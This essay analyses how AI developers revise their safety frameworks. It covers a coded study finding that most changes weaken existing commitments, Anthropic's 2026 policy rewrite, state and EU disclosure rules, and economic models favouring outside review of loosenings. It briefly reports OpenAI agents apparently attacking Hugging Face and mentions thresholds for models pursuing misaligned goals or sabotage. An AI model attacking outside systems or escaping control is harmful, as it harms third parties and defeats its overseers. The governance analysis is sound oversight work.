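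An outcome standard can be stricter than a list of required controls. If a company installs all ten controls on a list and users still get past them, it fails the standard despite complying with the list. But outsiders can check a list far more easily than an outcome. A company could install six controls and declare the outcome achieved, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it. For this reason, the critic of version 2.0 objected that almost nothing in the policy was still defined in advance.

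### Zhu's trace of 710 commitments

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) shows that the item-by-item test can be used on whole documents. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu classified each one as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, new, or relocated to a companion document or non-binding section.

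Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of the six dimensions of a commitment. The codebook ranks the strength of an obligation by its wording, from "must" and "will" through "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", down to "recommend". Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the company had guaranteed everything on it, whereas items after "for example" are only illustrations. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened and flagged it as mixed.

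Under these rules, Zhu found that 75 percent of material changes to existing commitments were weakenings, counting removals and relocations. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve pairs. No single developer accounts for the result, since leaving out any one gives a share between 67 and 78 percent. The rule for mixed changes affects the share more. The share is 70 percent without the 54 mixed changes and would be 58 percent if all of them counted as strengthenings.

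The 75 percent figure excludes the 173 new commitments, 26 of them from Anthropic's version 3.0 rewrite. If each addition counts as a tightening, weakenings make up 48 percent of all material changes. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became stricter or looser overall, because both weight every commitment equally, so a promise to pause development counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting. The 75 percent figure does show that when developers change existing commitments, they usually weaken them, and an item-by-item rule would catch those changes.

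Zhu also checked whether readers could learn of each change from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or announcement. In the eight pairs with such an account, readers could not identify 70 percent of weakenings from it (130 of 187), compared with 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). The gap appears in seven of the eight pairs. However, the significance test (p = 0.022) assumes that the changes are independent, and changes in the same revision are probably related.

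The gap also depends on Zhu's strict definition, which counts a change as unidentified if the company mentions the general class of commitment but not what happened to it. If mentioning the class is enough, the figures are nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Developers therefore leave out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but they describe weakenings more vaguely. In one case, Anthropic's first revision replaced a commitment to pause scaling when safety procedures lagged behind with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account.

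The main reason to doubt these figures is that every coder other than Zhu was a language model. One of Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Three fresh runs of the model agreed closely with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.92 to 0.94 on whether a change was material and 0.90 to 0.91 on its direction. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Their agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.92 on direction but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced a change, which is below the 0.667 that the measure's inventor treats as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

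Zhu, who had written the codebook and held the hypothesis, settled the disputes. The checks show that different Claude models apply the same rules similarly, but they don't show that a lawyer or a safety researcher would agree. On the shared sample, the share of weakenings was 77 and 78 percent in the two other models' codes and 85 percent in Zhu's, so all three found mostly weakenings. Two of the twelve pairs came from the policy of Anthropic, which built the Claude models, so a sceptic might prefer coders that no developer in the sample had built.

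### Earlier findings on xAI and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues had already reported weaker commitments in December 2025, using human judgment and a different method. Two of their twelve companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately, but now said only that it may do so.

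Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced three named safety councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding on deployment. An earlier threshold for AI research referred to progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. The new threshold compared progress with "historical rates". According to Zhu, DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

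When a company interprets its own commitments, a classifier should count the loss of a fixed reference point as a loosening. DeepMind replaced "2x" with vaguer wording, which it could apply more strictly than the old wording by treating a 50 percent acceleration as substantial. But it could also wait for a tripling, and nobody outside the company could show that it had broken its commitment. Stelling and colleagues lowered DeepMind's scores for this reason.

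They caution that the lower scores may not reflect weakening. A company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public document, and some changes may correct commitments that were badly calibrated at the start. Without a changelog and reasons, they argue, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, by contrast, mostly tightened its commitments. Zhu found ten strengthened, eleven added and six weakened.

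### Who should classify, and what to do with mixed changes

The company proposing a change should not have the final word on whether it tightens or loosens commitments. Companies described their own revisions as "adjusting", "sharpened" and "mostly clarificatory", and in each case an outside reader found at least one weaker commitment. Such descriptions need not be written in bad faith. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may be keen on what they have added, and describe a revision by theme without going through each commitment.

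The company knows best why it made each change, so it should draft the list of changes. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. An outside classifier could compare this list with a marked-up copy of the old version, such as the ones Anthropic has published for most of its recent revisions. Language models agree well on direction, so they could do much of the comparison, and people could decide the disputed items.

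Defining loosening in the framework would help the person who classifies changes but would not replace them. A California initiative on app-based drivers included provisions defining in advance what would count as an amendment to it. An appeal court struck those provisions down as an intrusion on the powers of both the legislature and the courts, according to Daily Journal's *Modification*. A company faces no such constitutional bar, but somebody still has to apply its definition to new wording, and that person controls which procedure each change goes through.

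The item-by-item test is best for choosing the procedure because it requires the fewest judgments about how much a safeguard is worth. The net and purpose tests suit the next stage, when the board or an outside body decides whether to approve a loosening. Anthropic could then use its argument about insiders as a reason to approve the change, but not as a reason to skip the approval process.

A company should split a revision that tightens some commitments and loosens others. Each of Zhu's twelve pairs included at least one weakening, so a rule that classified whole documents would send every revision through the slow procedure and delay the new commitments too. Splitting lets the stronger commitments take effect at once while the weaker ones wait. But a company that has already adopted the tightening has less to offer in exchange for the loosening.

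Some changes cannot be split, such as replacing a list of controls with an outcome standard. These should count as loosenings, as mixed changes do in Zhu's codebook. The company can often avoid this by redrafting. It could adopt the outcome standard immediately and keep the list as a minimum, then ask permission to drop a particular control once it has evidence that something else works better.

Doubtful cases should also go through the slow procedure, because a loosening mistaken for a tightening takes effect at once, with nobody checking it. A tightening mistaken for a loosening has to wait, but the company can follow the stricter rule in the meantime, since a framework doesn't stop it from being more careful than the text requires.

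## How AI developers' frameworks can be changed today

Anthropic uses the same procedure to tighten or loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the Board approves it after consulting the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. The amendment clause sets no waiting period, so the public may first see a loosened commitment on the day it takes effect.

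Both people who propose changes helped to found the company. Amodei is the chief executive, and the RSO is Sam McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The trustees are only consulted on amendments. Since April 2026, however, Anthropic has needed their approval for its choice of outside experts to review its Risk Reports, the assessments of its models' dangers that it publishes every three to six months. The trustees can reject a reviewer but can't stop the Board from loosening a threshold that the reviewer would look at. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's share prospectus in his AI newsletter and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

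Anthropic can change its framework quickly. It put five versions into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, some of which loosened some commitments while tightening others. Version 3.4 no longer required fully unredacted Risk Reports to go to all regular-clearance staff, only to at least 200 employees. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version, which the company was already doing.

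In May, version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. This requirement is harder to meet, which loosens the policy. But the weapon now needs only the potential for consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, which tightens it. The changelog describes the edit as better tracking "the threat model of concern". Under an item-by-item test, the edit would count as a mixed change and have to go through the slow procedure, which Anthropic does not have.

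The other large developers also did not make their commitments harder to weaken than to strengthen, at least in the texts they published in 2025. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of safety leaders, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and the Board can reverse the decision. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, better testing and safeguards might lead to new requirements or make existing ones unnecessary, and the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews the update in either case. Google DeepMind and Meta wrote that they expected their frameworks to evolve, but set out little procedure for changing them.

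In February 2025 xAI published a draft of its safety framework and planned to replace it within three months, but took about six. Missing the date had no effect on the draft, whereas default tightening would have brought a stricter text into effect when the three months ended.

### Provisions that work in one direction

Anthropic's policy has a neutral amendment clause, but several of its other provisions make it hard to loosen. The strongest is Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as robust over time. This is a non-regression test, which requires that a change not lower the existing level of protection. Its fixed baseline is the first set of filters Anthropic built.

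The test applies to Anthropic's actions, not to its amendments to the policy. The company can replace a filter only with one that is at least as good, but the Board could delete that promise by the ordinary procedure. The promise also appears in a table column that, according to a footnote, only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

A weaker version covers every safeguard that Anthropic describes in a Risk Report. The company must either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. It also "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes. If Anthropic switched off a filter for a week, it would have to report the change if it was noteworthy, but the provision would not require it to try to keep risk from rising during that week.

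Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it could not achieve it. The aim is to push teams to do work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. Anthropic can still lower a goal for other reasons, and a company that has missed a target can often find one, such as that the planned method no longer suits its models. Outsiders can partly check these changes, because Risk Reports must cover changes to the Roadmap and missed goals, and Anthropic keeps old versions online.

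So far, Anthropic seems to have mostly tightened the Roadmap. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for running them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company also met its goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks that works at least as well as the combined efforts of its bug-bounty participants. These cases don't test the provision, though, because Anthropic met the goals and had no reason to lower them.

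### When a rival's risks become a reason

Anthropic's Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead relies in major part on marginal risk analysis, the argument that the company's own models add relatively little danger given the danger other developers' models already pose. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform them. If Anthropic also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

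The trustees' approval is the closest the policy comes to outside consent, but the Board needs it only for the Risk Report. The Board does not need their approval to amend the clause that gives them this power, so it can remove their veto whenever it chooses.

OpenAI's 2025 framework deals with a similar situation by letting the company lower its required safeguards without amending the text. A rival must first release a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set itself four conditions for responding:

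- it has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it has assessed that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Under these conditions, the escape clause comes with a burden of proof, a duty to publish and a minimum level of protection. But the minimum depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 of every 100 attacks and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 60 and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival's filters stopped only 10, OpenAI's could fall to 20. The condition on overall risk might not prevent this, because attackers can already use the rival's model and weaker filters at OpenAI may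 add little to the total. OpenAI itself also judges whether it has met the conditions.

Anthropic's arrangement sets no such minimum level for safeguards, but it involves a second body. A developer could require both outside approval and safeguards that stay above a fixed level.

Anthropic has also made promises that depend on what competitors do and can only raise its standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, though it might not delay a model in the meantime. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it can. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay its models until it can make a strong argument that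 the risk is contained or no longer believes its lead is significant.

The last two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated research. In November 2026 the company declared that threshold met, based on its expectations for future models. But Zinner points out that in the system card (the safety documentation) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold. The RSO therefore has to decide whether the company now has, or will "imminently" have, a highly capable model.

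### The February 2026 rewrite

Probably the biggest loosening of any framework so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did.

In version 3.0, Anthropic put its own plans in one column of a table and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For automated research, for example, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. For itself, Anthropic promises "moonshot" security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment assessments and better internal red-teaming.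 It could do all of this and still fall short of level 4. Anthropic justified the split by arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies might set the pace.

The rewrite also added Risk Reports, the Roadmap, and a requirement for external review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. Anyone who valued openness more than a promise to pause could see the rewrite as an improvement overall.

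Under the amendment clause of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Board could adopt version 3.0 after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need the Trust's agreement. Anthropic published the new text and an announcement on the day the policy took effect, but it documented the changes in less detail than for much smaller amendments. When it edited a footnote in 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from its security standard, it gave a paragraph of reasons in the changelog and published a marked-up copy. The changelog entry for version 3.0 calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Anthropic's policy page lists marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not of 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might be hard to read, but Anthropic could have listed the commitments it dropped.

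Anthropic made the change as it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned automated research, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had identified and mitigated the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. The timing doesn't establish a motive, and a rewrite of this size must have begun well before 10 February. But a reader would want somebody outside the company to have a say in a change made in these circumstances.

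Critics focused on the broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people had relied on it when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later listed the loss of the unilateral commitment to slow or stop among his complaints about Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei responded by citing, among other things, the company's support for California's SB 53, its aggressive filtering of biological content and its delay of the Mythos model.

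*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended the rewrite. It acknowledged that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people, but argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise.

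The defence is right about the procedure, but this does not really answer the critics. People treated the commitment as firm because of its wording, while the amendment clause left it about as easy to change as any other sentence in the document. Anyone who had planned around the commitment would have needed to read the amendment clause just as closely.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, took a position between the two sides. It welcomed the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, although they still rely largely on self-reporting. It argued that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. The main risk it identified was that other developers could use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

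### What would have slowed or stopped the rewrite

A supermajority requirement would probably have made little difference. The argument for the rewrite concerned Anthropic's position among its competitors, and it could easily have persuaded all of the company's directors. Requiring the LTBT's consent would have mattered only if the trustees disagreed with the Board, and the published policy doesn't show whether they did.

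If Anthropic had published version 3.0 as a draft on 24 February and observed a sixty-day waiting period, the policy would have taken effect on 25 April. Critics would have had two months to respond before it was final.

There is also some evidence that a sixty-day wait would have improved the text. Version 3.1 followed on 2 April, 37 days after the rewrite, because readers had noticed unclear language in two places. The threshold for automated research referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean doubling either the pace of progress, as Anthropic intended, or the productivity of researchers. It was also unclear whether Anthropic could still pause development when the policy did not require it.

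An escape clause with a strict condition could have prevented the rewrite, at least in February. Anthropic feared that it might pause while others moved ahead without strong safeguards. It wrote in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but looked likely enough to prepare for. If the old policy had let the central commitment lapse only after an outside body confirmed that a competitor had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, Anthropic would have had to keep the commitment until then. It could reasonably object that by that point it would be too late to plan. A drafter could partly meet this objection by letting the company prepare the replacement text in advance, to take effect once the condition was met.

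A flat ban would also have prevented the rewrite, but with the drawback that GovAI identified. If Anthropic would not have paused alone, a ban would have preserved a promise that the company did not intend to keep.

Anthropic could have split the revision, adopting the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the external reviews on 24 February and leaving version 2.2's central promise in place while the argument about it continued. This would have removed one drawback of delaying the decision on that promise, because the other measures did not have to wait for it.

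### Tightening by announcement

Developers have tightened their practices much faster, often without amending their frameworks. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By 7 August, 18 days later, it had paused internal work on its unreleased Astra model wherever that work did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a revision of the rules would follow. Changing conduct before the rules suits an emergency, because having to amend the document first would only delay the stronger controls.

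Anthropic did something similar in November without an incident to prompt it. Amodei announced the 14-day wait before new models may help build their successors, along with higher safety and security standards for starting to train the next generation. As a result, Anthropic moved the start of its next training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. The delay could be longer if the safeguards are not ready, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

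Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets minimum commitments, and the company can go beyond them without a vote. This fully meets one half of a one-way rule, which is that commitments should be easy to tighten.

But a tightening outside the framework is also easy to reverse. Amodei described the November measures as voluntary first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, the company could shorten the 14-day wait without a Board vote, consultation with the LTBT or an entry in the changelog. The rule that protects the formal text would not cover these measures, which are the company's newest and strictest commitments.

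Companies can also narrow a commitment in practice without withdrawing it. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI made the same promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomed this but reported in December that the companies were not giving all the access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Because the promise was not in a document with amendment rules, no procedure existed for approving the narrower version.

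A developer could close this gap by requiring any publicly announced safeguard to enter the framework within, for example, thirty days, after which weakening it would require the slow procedure. The developer might then announce fewer safeguards, or describe them as experiments with an end date, in which case the public would at least know how long the promise was supposed to last.

### Legal duties when a framework changes

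California's SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. The developer must publish and justify any material change within thirty days, whether the change adds a safeguard or removes one, and no regulator has to approve it. A developer could therefore legally raise a capability threshold, release a model under the new threshold the next day, and explain the change four weeks later.

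The duty to justify changes publicly still makes loosening somewhat harder than tightening, since a weaker safeguard is harder to justify than a stronger one. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These provisions make it riskier for a developer to break a rule quietly, but the developer can still change the rule openly.

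Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must explain changes in more detail and report them to a regulator sooner. They must attach a changelog to every update, with a version number, the date, and an account of how and why they changed the framework. They must also give the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising such models, access to the updated text within five business days of confirming it. The Office can therefore examine a loosening well before California's deadline would expire, but the signatory can act on the change without waiting for a response. The Code binds only its signatories, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

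The Code slightly favours tightening. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art" and reassess them every twelve months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that a framework's adequacy has been or will be materially undermined. A revision that put a framework clearly behind the state of the art would conflict with the Code, even if the company carefully explained the change. But large developers strongly influence what counts as state of the art. If several of them loosened the same commitment at around the same time, each could argue that it had kept up with the others.

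New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to review their safety protocols every year and republish them after material modifications. It, too, had no separate rule for changes that weaken a protocol. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

A company may also decide which of its documents the law applies to. Anthropic says in the RSP that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Calvin criticised the one it wrote for California as a weaker supplement to the RSP, with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. If that is the framework the law covers, the duty to justify a change within thirty days may apply only to that document. Anthropic could then loosen the RSP, the policy that most outsiders read and quote, and would have to publish only the changelog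 that the RSP's own amendment clause requires.

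## The argument for treating the two directions differently

Most safety frameworks, like California's SB 53, put a tightening and a loosening through the same procedure. Anyone who wants a harder procedure for loosening has to justify the difference. The argument for it has four premises:

1. When a developer reconsiders a commitment, it errs mostly towards loosening.
2. A wrong loosening costs far more than a wrong tightening.
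3. The developer knows more by then, but its new evidence does not usually outweigh its bias.
4. Extra process on loosening corrects the bias.

A missing safeguard could lead to a catastrophe, while an unnecessary one wastes money and time. This difference is a reason for a developer to be careful, but it does not by itself justify having separate procedures for tightening and loosening commitments.

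### One line for both directions

Suppose that relaxing a safeguard brings a gain C, for example from an earlier launch, and that the looser rule fails with probability q, causing a loss L. Relaxing makes sense if the expected loss, qL, is less than C, which means that q is less than C/L. If q is greater than C/L, it makes sense to keep the safeguard, or to add it where there is none.

If C is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is 1 percent. If L rises to 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. Fewer relaxations are then worthwhile, but the same threshold still applies to both tightening and loosening. A developer that counted the whole loss would apply it without any special rule.

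Uncertainty about q does not change this. If q is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 5 percent, the developer can use the average, 2.75 percent, and keep the safeguard.

### A company that bears part of the loss

An AI company bears only part of the loss when a safeguard fails. Its share price may collapse and courts may award damages, but a pandemic would mostly harm people unconnected with the company. Let s be the company's share of the loss, and suppose for simplicity that it keeps the whole gain. It profits from relaxing whenever qsL is less than C, so its threshold is q = C/(sL). With C = 1, L = 100 and s = 0.1, the company relaxes at any risk up to 10 percent, while society's threshold is 1 percent.

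| Probability of failure | Society's net gain from relaxing | Company's net gain from relaxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.5 | +0.95 |
| 5% | −4 | +0.5 |
| 20% | −19 | −1 |

In this example, society wants the safeguard whenever the risk is above 1 percent, while the company wants it only above 10 percent. When the company proposes a relaxation, the risk could be 0.5 percent, where society would agree, or 5 percent, where it would not. When the company proposes a tightening, the risk must be above 10 percent by its own estimate, so society would want the safeguard too. Loosenings therefore need an outside check and tightenings don't, because the company accepts more risk than society does before it wants a safeguard.

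The company won't necessarily tighten its commitments just because the procedure is easy. Between 1 and 10 percent, society wants safeguards that the company has no reason to propose.

With the same numbers, a wrong loosening can do more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. The worst relaxation that the company would still want has a risk of just under 10 percent and a net loss to society of about 9, which is an expected loss of 10 minus the gain of 1. The worst unnecessary safeguard makes society forgo only the gain of 1. In general, the larger figure is C/s − C, which does not depend on L. If the company bore half of the loss, the two mistakes would be equally harmful at worst.

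The size of the loss does matter if it exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose the company is worth 10 in these units and can lose no more than that. If L rises from 100 to 1,000, s falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The company's line stays at 10 percent, while society's drops to 0.1 percent. The bias is therefore greatest for the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover.

The result also depends on how much of the gain the company keeps. If it kept only a tenth of the gain and bore a tenth of the loss, it would accept the same risks as society would. A company that expected small profits and enormous damages would be too cautious, and the argument would then support extra process for tightening. Chip rules that powerful states would write for other people's hardware raise a similar worry about tightening.

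The evidence that AI developers are biased towards loosening their commitments is indirect. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026 was that the old one had created perverse incentives. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Zhu's finding that most changes to existing commitments weaken them is also consistent with such a bias. But an incentive to err does not prove that the company erred, and some of the weakenings Zhu counted may have been sensible.

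### A saver who expects to be tempted

A company usually knows more about its models than outsiders do, so a rule that forbids all loosening wastes useful knowledge. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied the same problem in a person saving for later life.

The person divides resources y between spending now (c) and saving for later (k). When planning ahead, the person wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the satisfaction from spending now and later, and θ measures how urgent present needs turn out to be. When the time comes to choose, the person instead maximises θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1, which gives the future too little weight. The strength of the temptation to spend now is 1 − β.

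Only the person observes θ. If an outsider could verify it, a contract could prescribe the right amount of saving for each level of need, and temptation would do no harm. Without verification, someone with a large medical bill and someone who wants a holiday can both claim to have a great need. In the model, the planner can only remove options in advance and cannot use fines or transfers.

The best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. A tempted person with need θ chooses as an untempted person with need θ/β would. If θ/β is higher than the greatest need anyone can have, no genuine need could justify the choice, so allowing it has no benefit. Amador and colleagues prove that the minimum should also bind when θ/β is somewhat below that level.

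The best rule is a floor with complete freedom above it only if needs are distributed in a certain way. Let F(θ) be the share of people with needs up to θ, and f(θ) the density at that level. The quantity F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must never fall as θ rises towards the point where the floor starts to bind, which means that the density must not drop too steeply. When β is 0.5, the density may fall by at most about 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in θ, and when β is 0.9, by at most about 11 percent. Many common distributions meet this condition. Where it fails, the planner can do better by also removing some options above the floor.

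For example, if U and W are both logarithms, needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8, the best floor is 44 percent of total resources. It binds for the half of people with the greatest needs. Someone with the highest need should ideally save 40 percent, would save only 35 percent without the floor, and must save 44 percent with it. Even the best rule is therefore too strict for those who most deserve an exception, because it applies equally to people who are only tempted.

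The savings floor should be higher when temptation is stronger, which corresponds to a lower β. At β = 0.7, the floor rises to 46 percent and binds for 69 percent of people. When β is 0.5 or lower, it binds for everyone, and the best rule makes everyone save half.

Amador and colleagues also apply their model to people who ignore a benefit their choices bring to others, such as the look of a well-kept house to the neighbours. β is then the share of the total benefit that a person takes into account, which corresponds to the company's s. A company with s = 0.1 is far more biased than the savers in the example. If its circumstances varied no more than theirs, the best rule would leave it no discretion. But its circumstances may well vary much more, which would make discretion more valuable.

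### What the savings model leaves out

The savings floor restricts people in only one direction, since anyone may save more than the minimum. A safety framework is similar if the company may exceed its safeguards but not undercut them. But the person in the model sets the floor once, before the temptation arrives, and the model includes no way to revise it. A developer, by contrast, amends its framework repeatedly, sometimes when a finished AI model is ready for release.

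*Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) models a government that sets itself a spending rule and can reconsider it every year before learning that year's needs. The government would keep the original rule each time if each year's needs were independent of the last year's, but would want to change it if needs persisted from year to year.

The reason is that, when needs persist, the best original rule includes an odd threat that high spending this year will lead to excessively lax limits next year. Those limits would hurt a government with low needs more than one with high needs, because its needs will probably still be low next year, so it is less inclined to exaggerate them now. When next year comes, however, the government would prefer stricter limits and would like to cancel the threat.

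Evidence about AI safeguards also tends to persist. A filter that proves unnecessary this year will probably be unnecessary next year, so the reassuring result for needs that are independent from one period to the next does not carry over to safety frameworks. In some settings, the models also do not support easy tightening, because it would let the government cancel the lax limits and so remove the threat. It is hard to imagine an AI company using such a threat, but the models alone do not settle how a framework should change.

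The government in this model also reconsiders its rule while it is still impartial. A company would come closest to this by deciding on relaxations well before it knows which AI model they would help.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) fits one-way rules more closely because it allows checking. In its model, someone with a bias towards higher actions knows more than the person who sets the limits, but an audit can verify the information at a cost. If audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The biased party may do anything below the threshold without asking, or request an audit and receive permission for the action that the evidence justifies. Similarly, a framework could let the company tighten freely but require an outside review of its evidence before loosening.

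The result depends on the audit being cheap. When it costs more, the best rule may require verification only for intermediate actions, according to the abstract of a later version by Halac and Yared. Verifying how dangerous an AI model is often costs a lot, and may not give a clear answer however much is spent.

These models also assume that the savers and governments follow the rule. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, the government can ignore the limits, and the only deterrent is penalties that are limited in size and also hurt society. A voluntary safety framework is closer to this case.

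### Pressure to tighten for the wrong reasons

Companies can also tighten for bad reasons. One may add a safeguard for show, or support a strict standard because it would burden a smaller rival more. In the earlier notation, a company that gains an extra benefit B from tightening, regardless of the effect on safety, will tighten whenever qsL + B is more than C. If B is 0.95, it will tighten at any risk above 0.5 percent, although society would want the safeguard only above 1 percent.

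Such mistakes do limited damage in this example. With an unnecessary safeguard, society loses at most a gain of 1, compared with a loss of 9 from the worst relaxation that the company would want. A safeguard for show may do almost no harm, although it takes staff time away from useful work.

A company that tightens its own framework binds only itself. Burdening a rival usually takes a law or an industry standard, and those have their own procedures. The worry that tightening could be used against competitors is therefore stronger for a standard that several companies must follow than for one developer's policy. If such a standard were easy to tighten, a large company could use that to burden smaller competitors, who would have good reason to ask that tightening go through some process too.

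### When a safeguard makes the world less safe

The calculation so far includes only lost business and lost usefulness as the downsides of a safeguard. A safeguard could also increase the danger, and this was Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 of its policy. The total risk of a catastrophe depends on every developer. If one company pauses to build protections while the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the paused company loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Its restraint could then leave everyone worse off, even if its own models became safer.

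To include this in the formula, suppose that keeping the safeguard makes a catastrophe through a rival's models more likely by d. Relaxing it then brings C plus dL, so society should relax when q is below C/L + d. With the earlier numbers and a d of 2 percentage points, society's threshold rises from 1 to 3 percent. If the company bears the same tenth of a loss caused by a rival, its own threshold rises from 10 to 12 percent. The argument justifies some relaxations that seemed wrong before, but the gap between the two thresholds is still 9 percentage points.

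It also gives the company another number to estimate in its own favour. To defend a relaxation with a risk of 5 percent, the company only has to claim that d is a little over 4 points. An outsider would find that hard to refute, because d depends on how rivals would behave if the company held back. Every developer can make the same claim about its rivals, and if they all act on it, they all relax their commitments.

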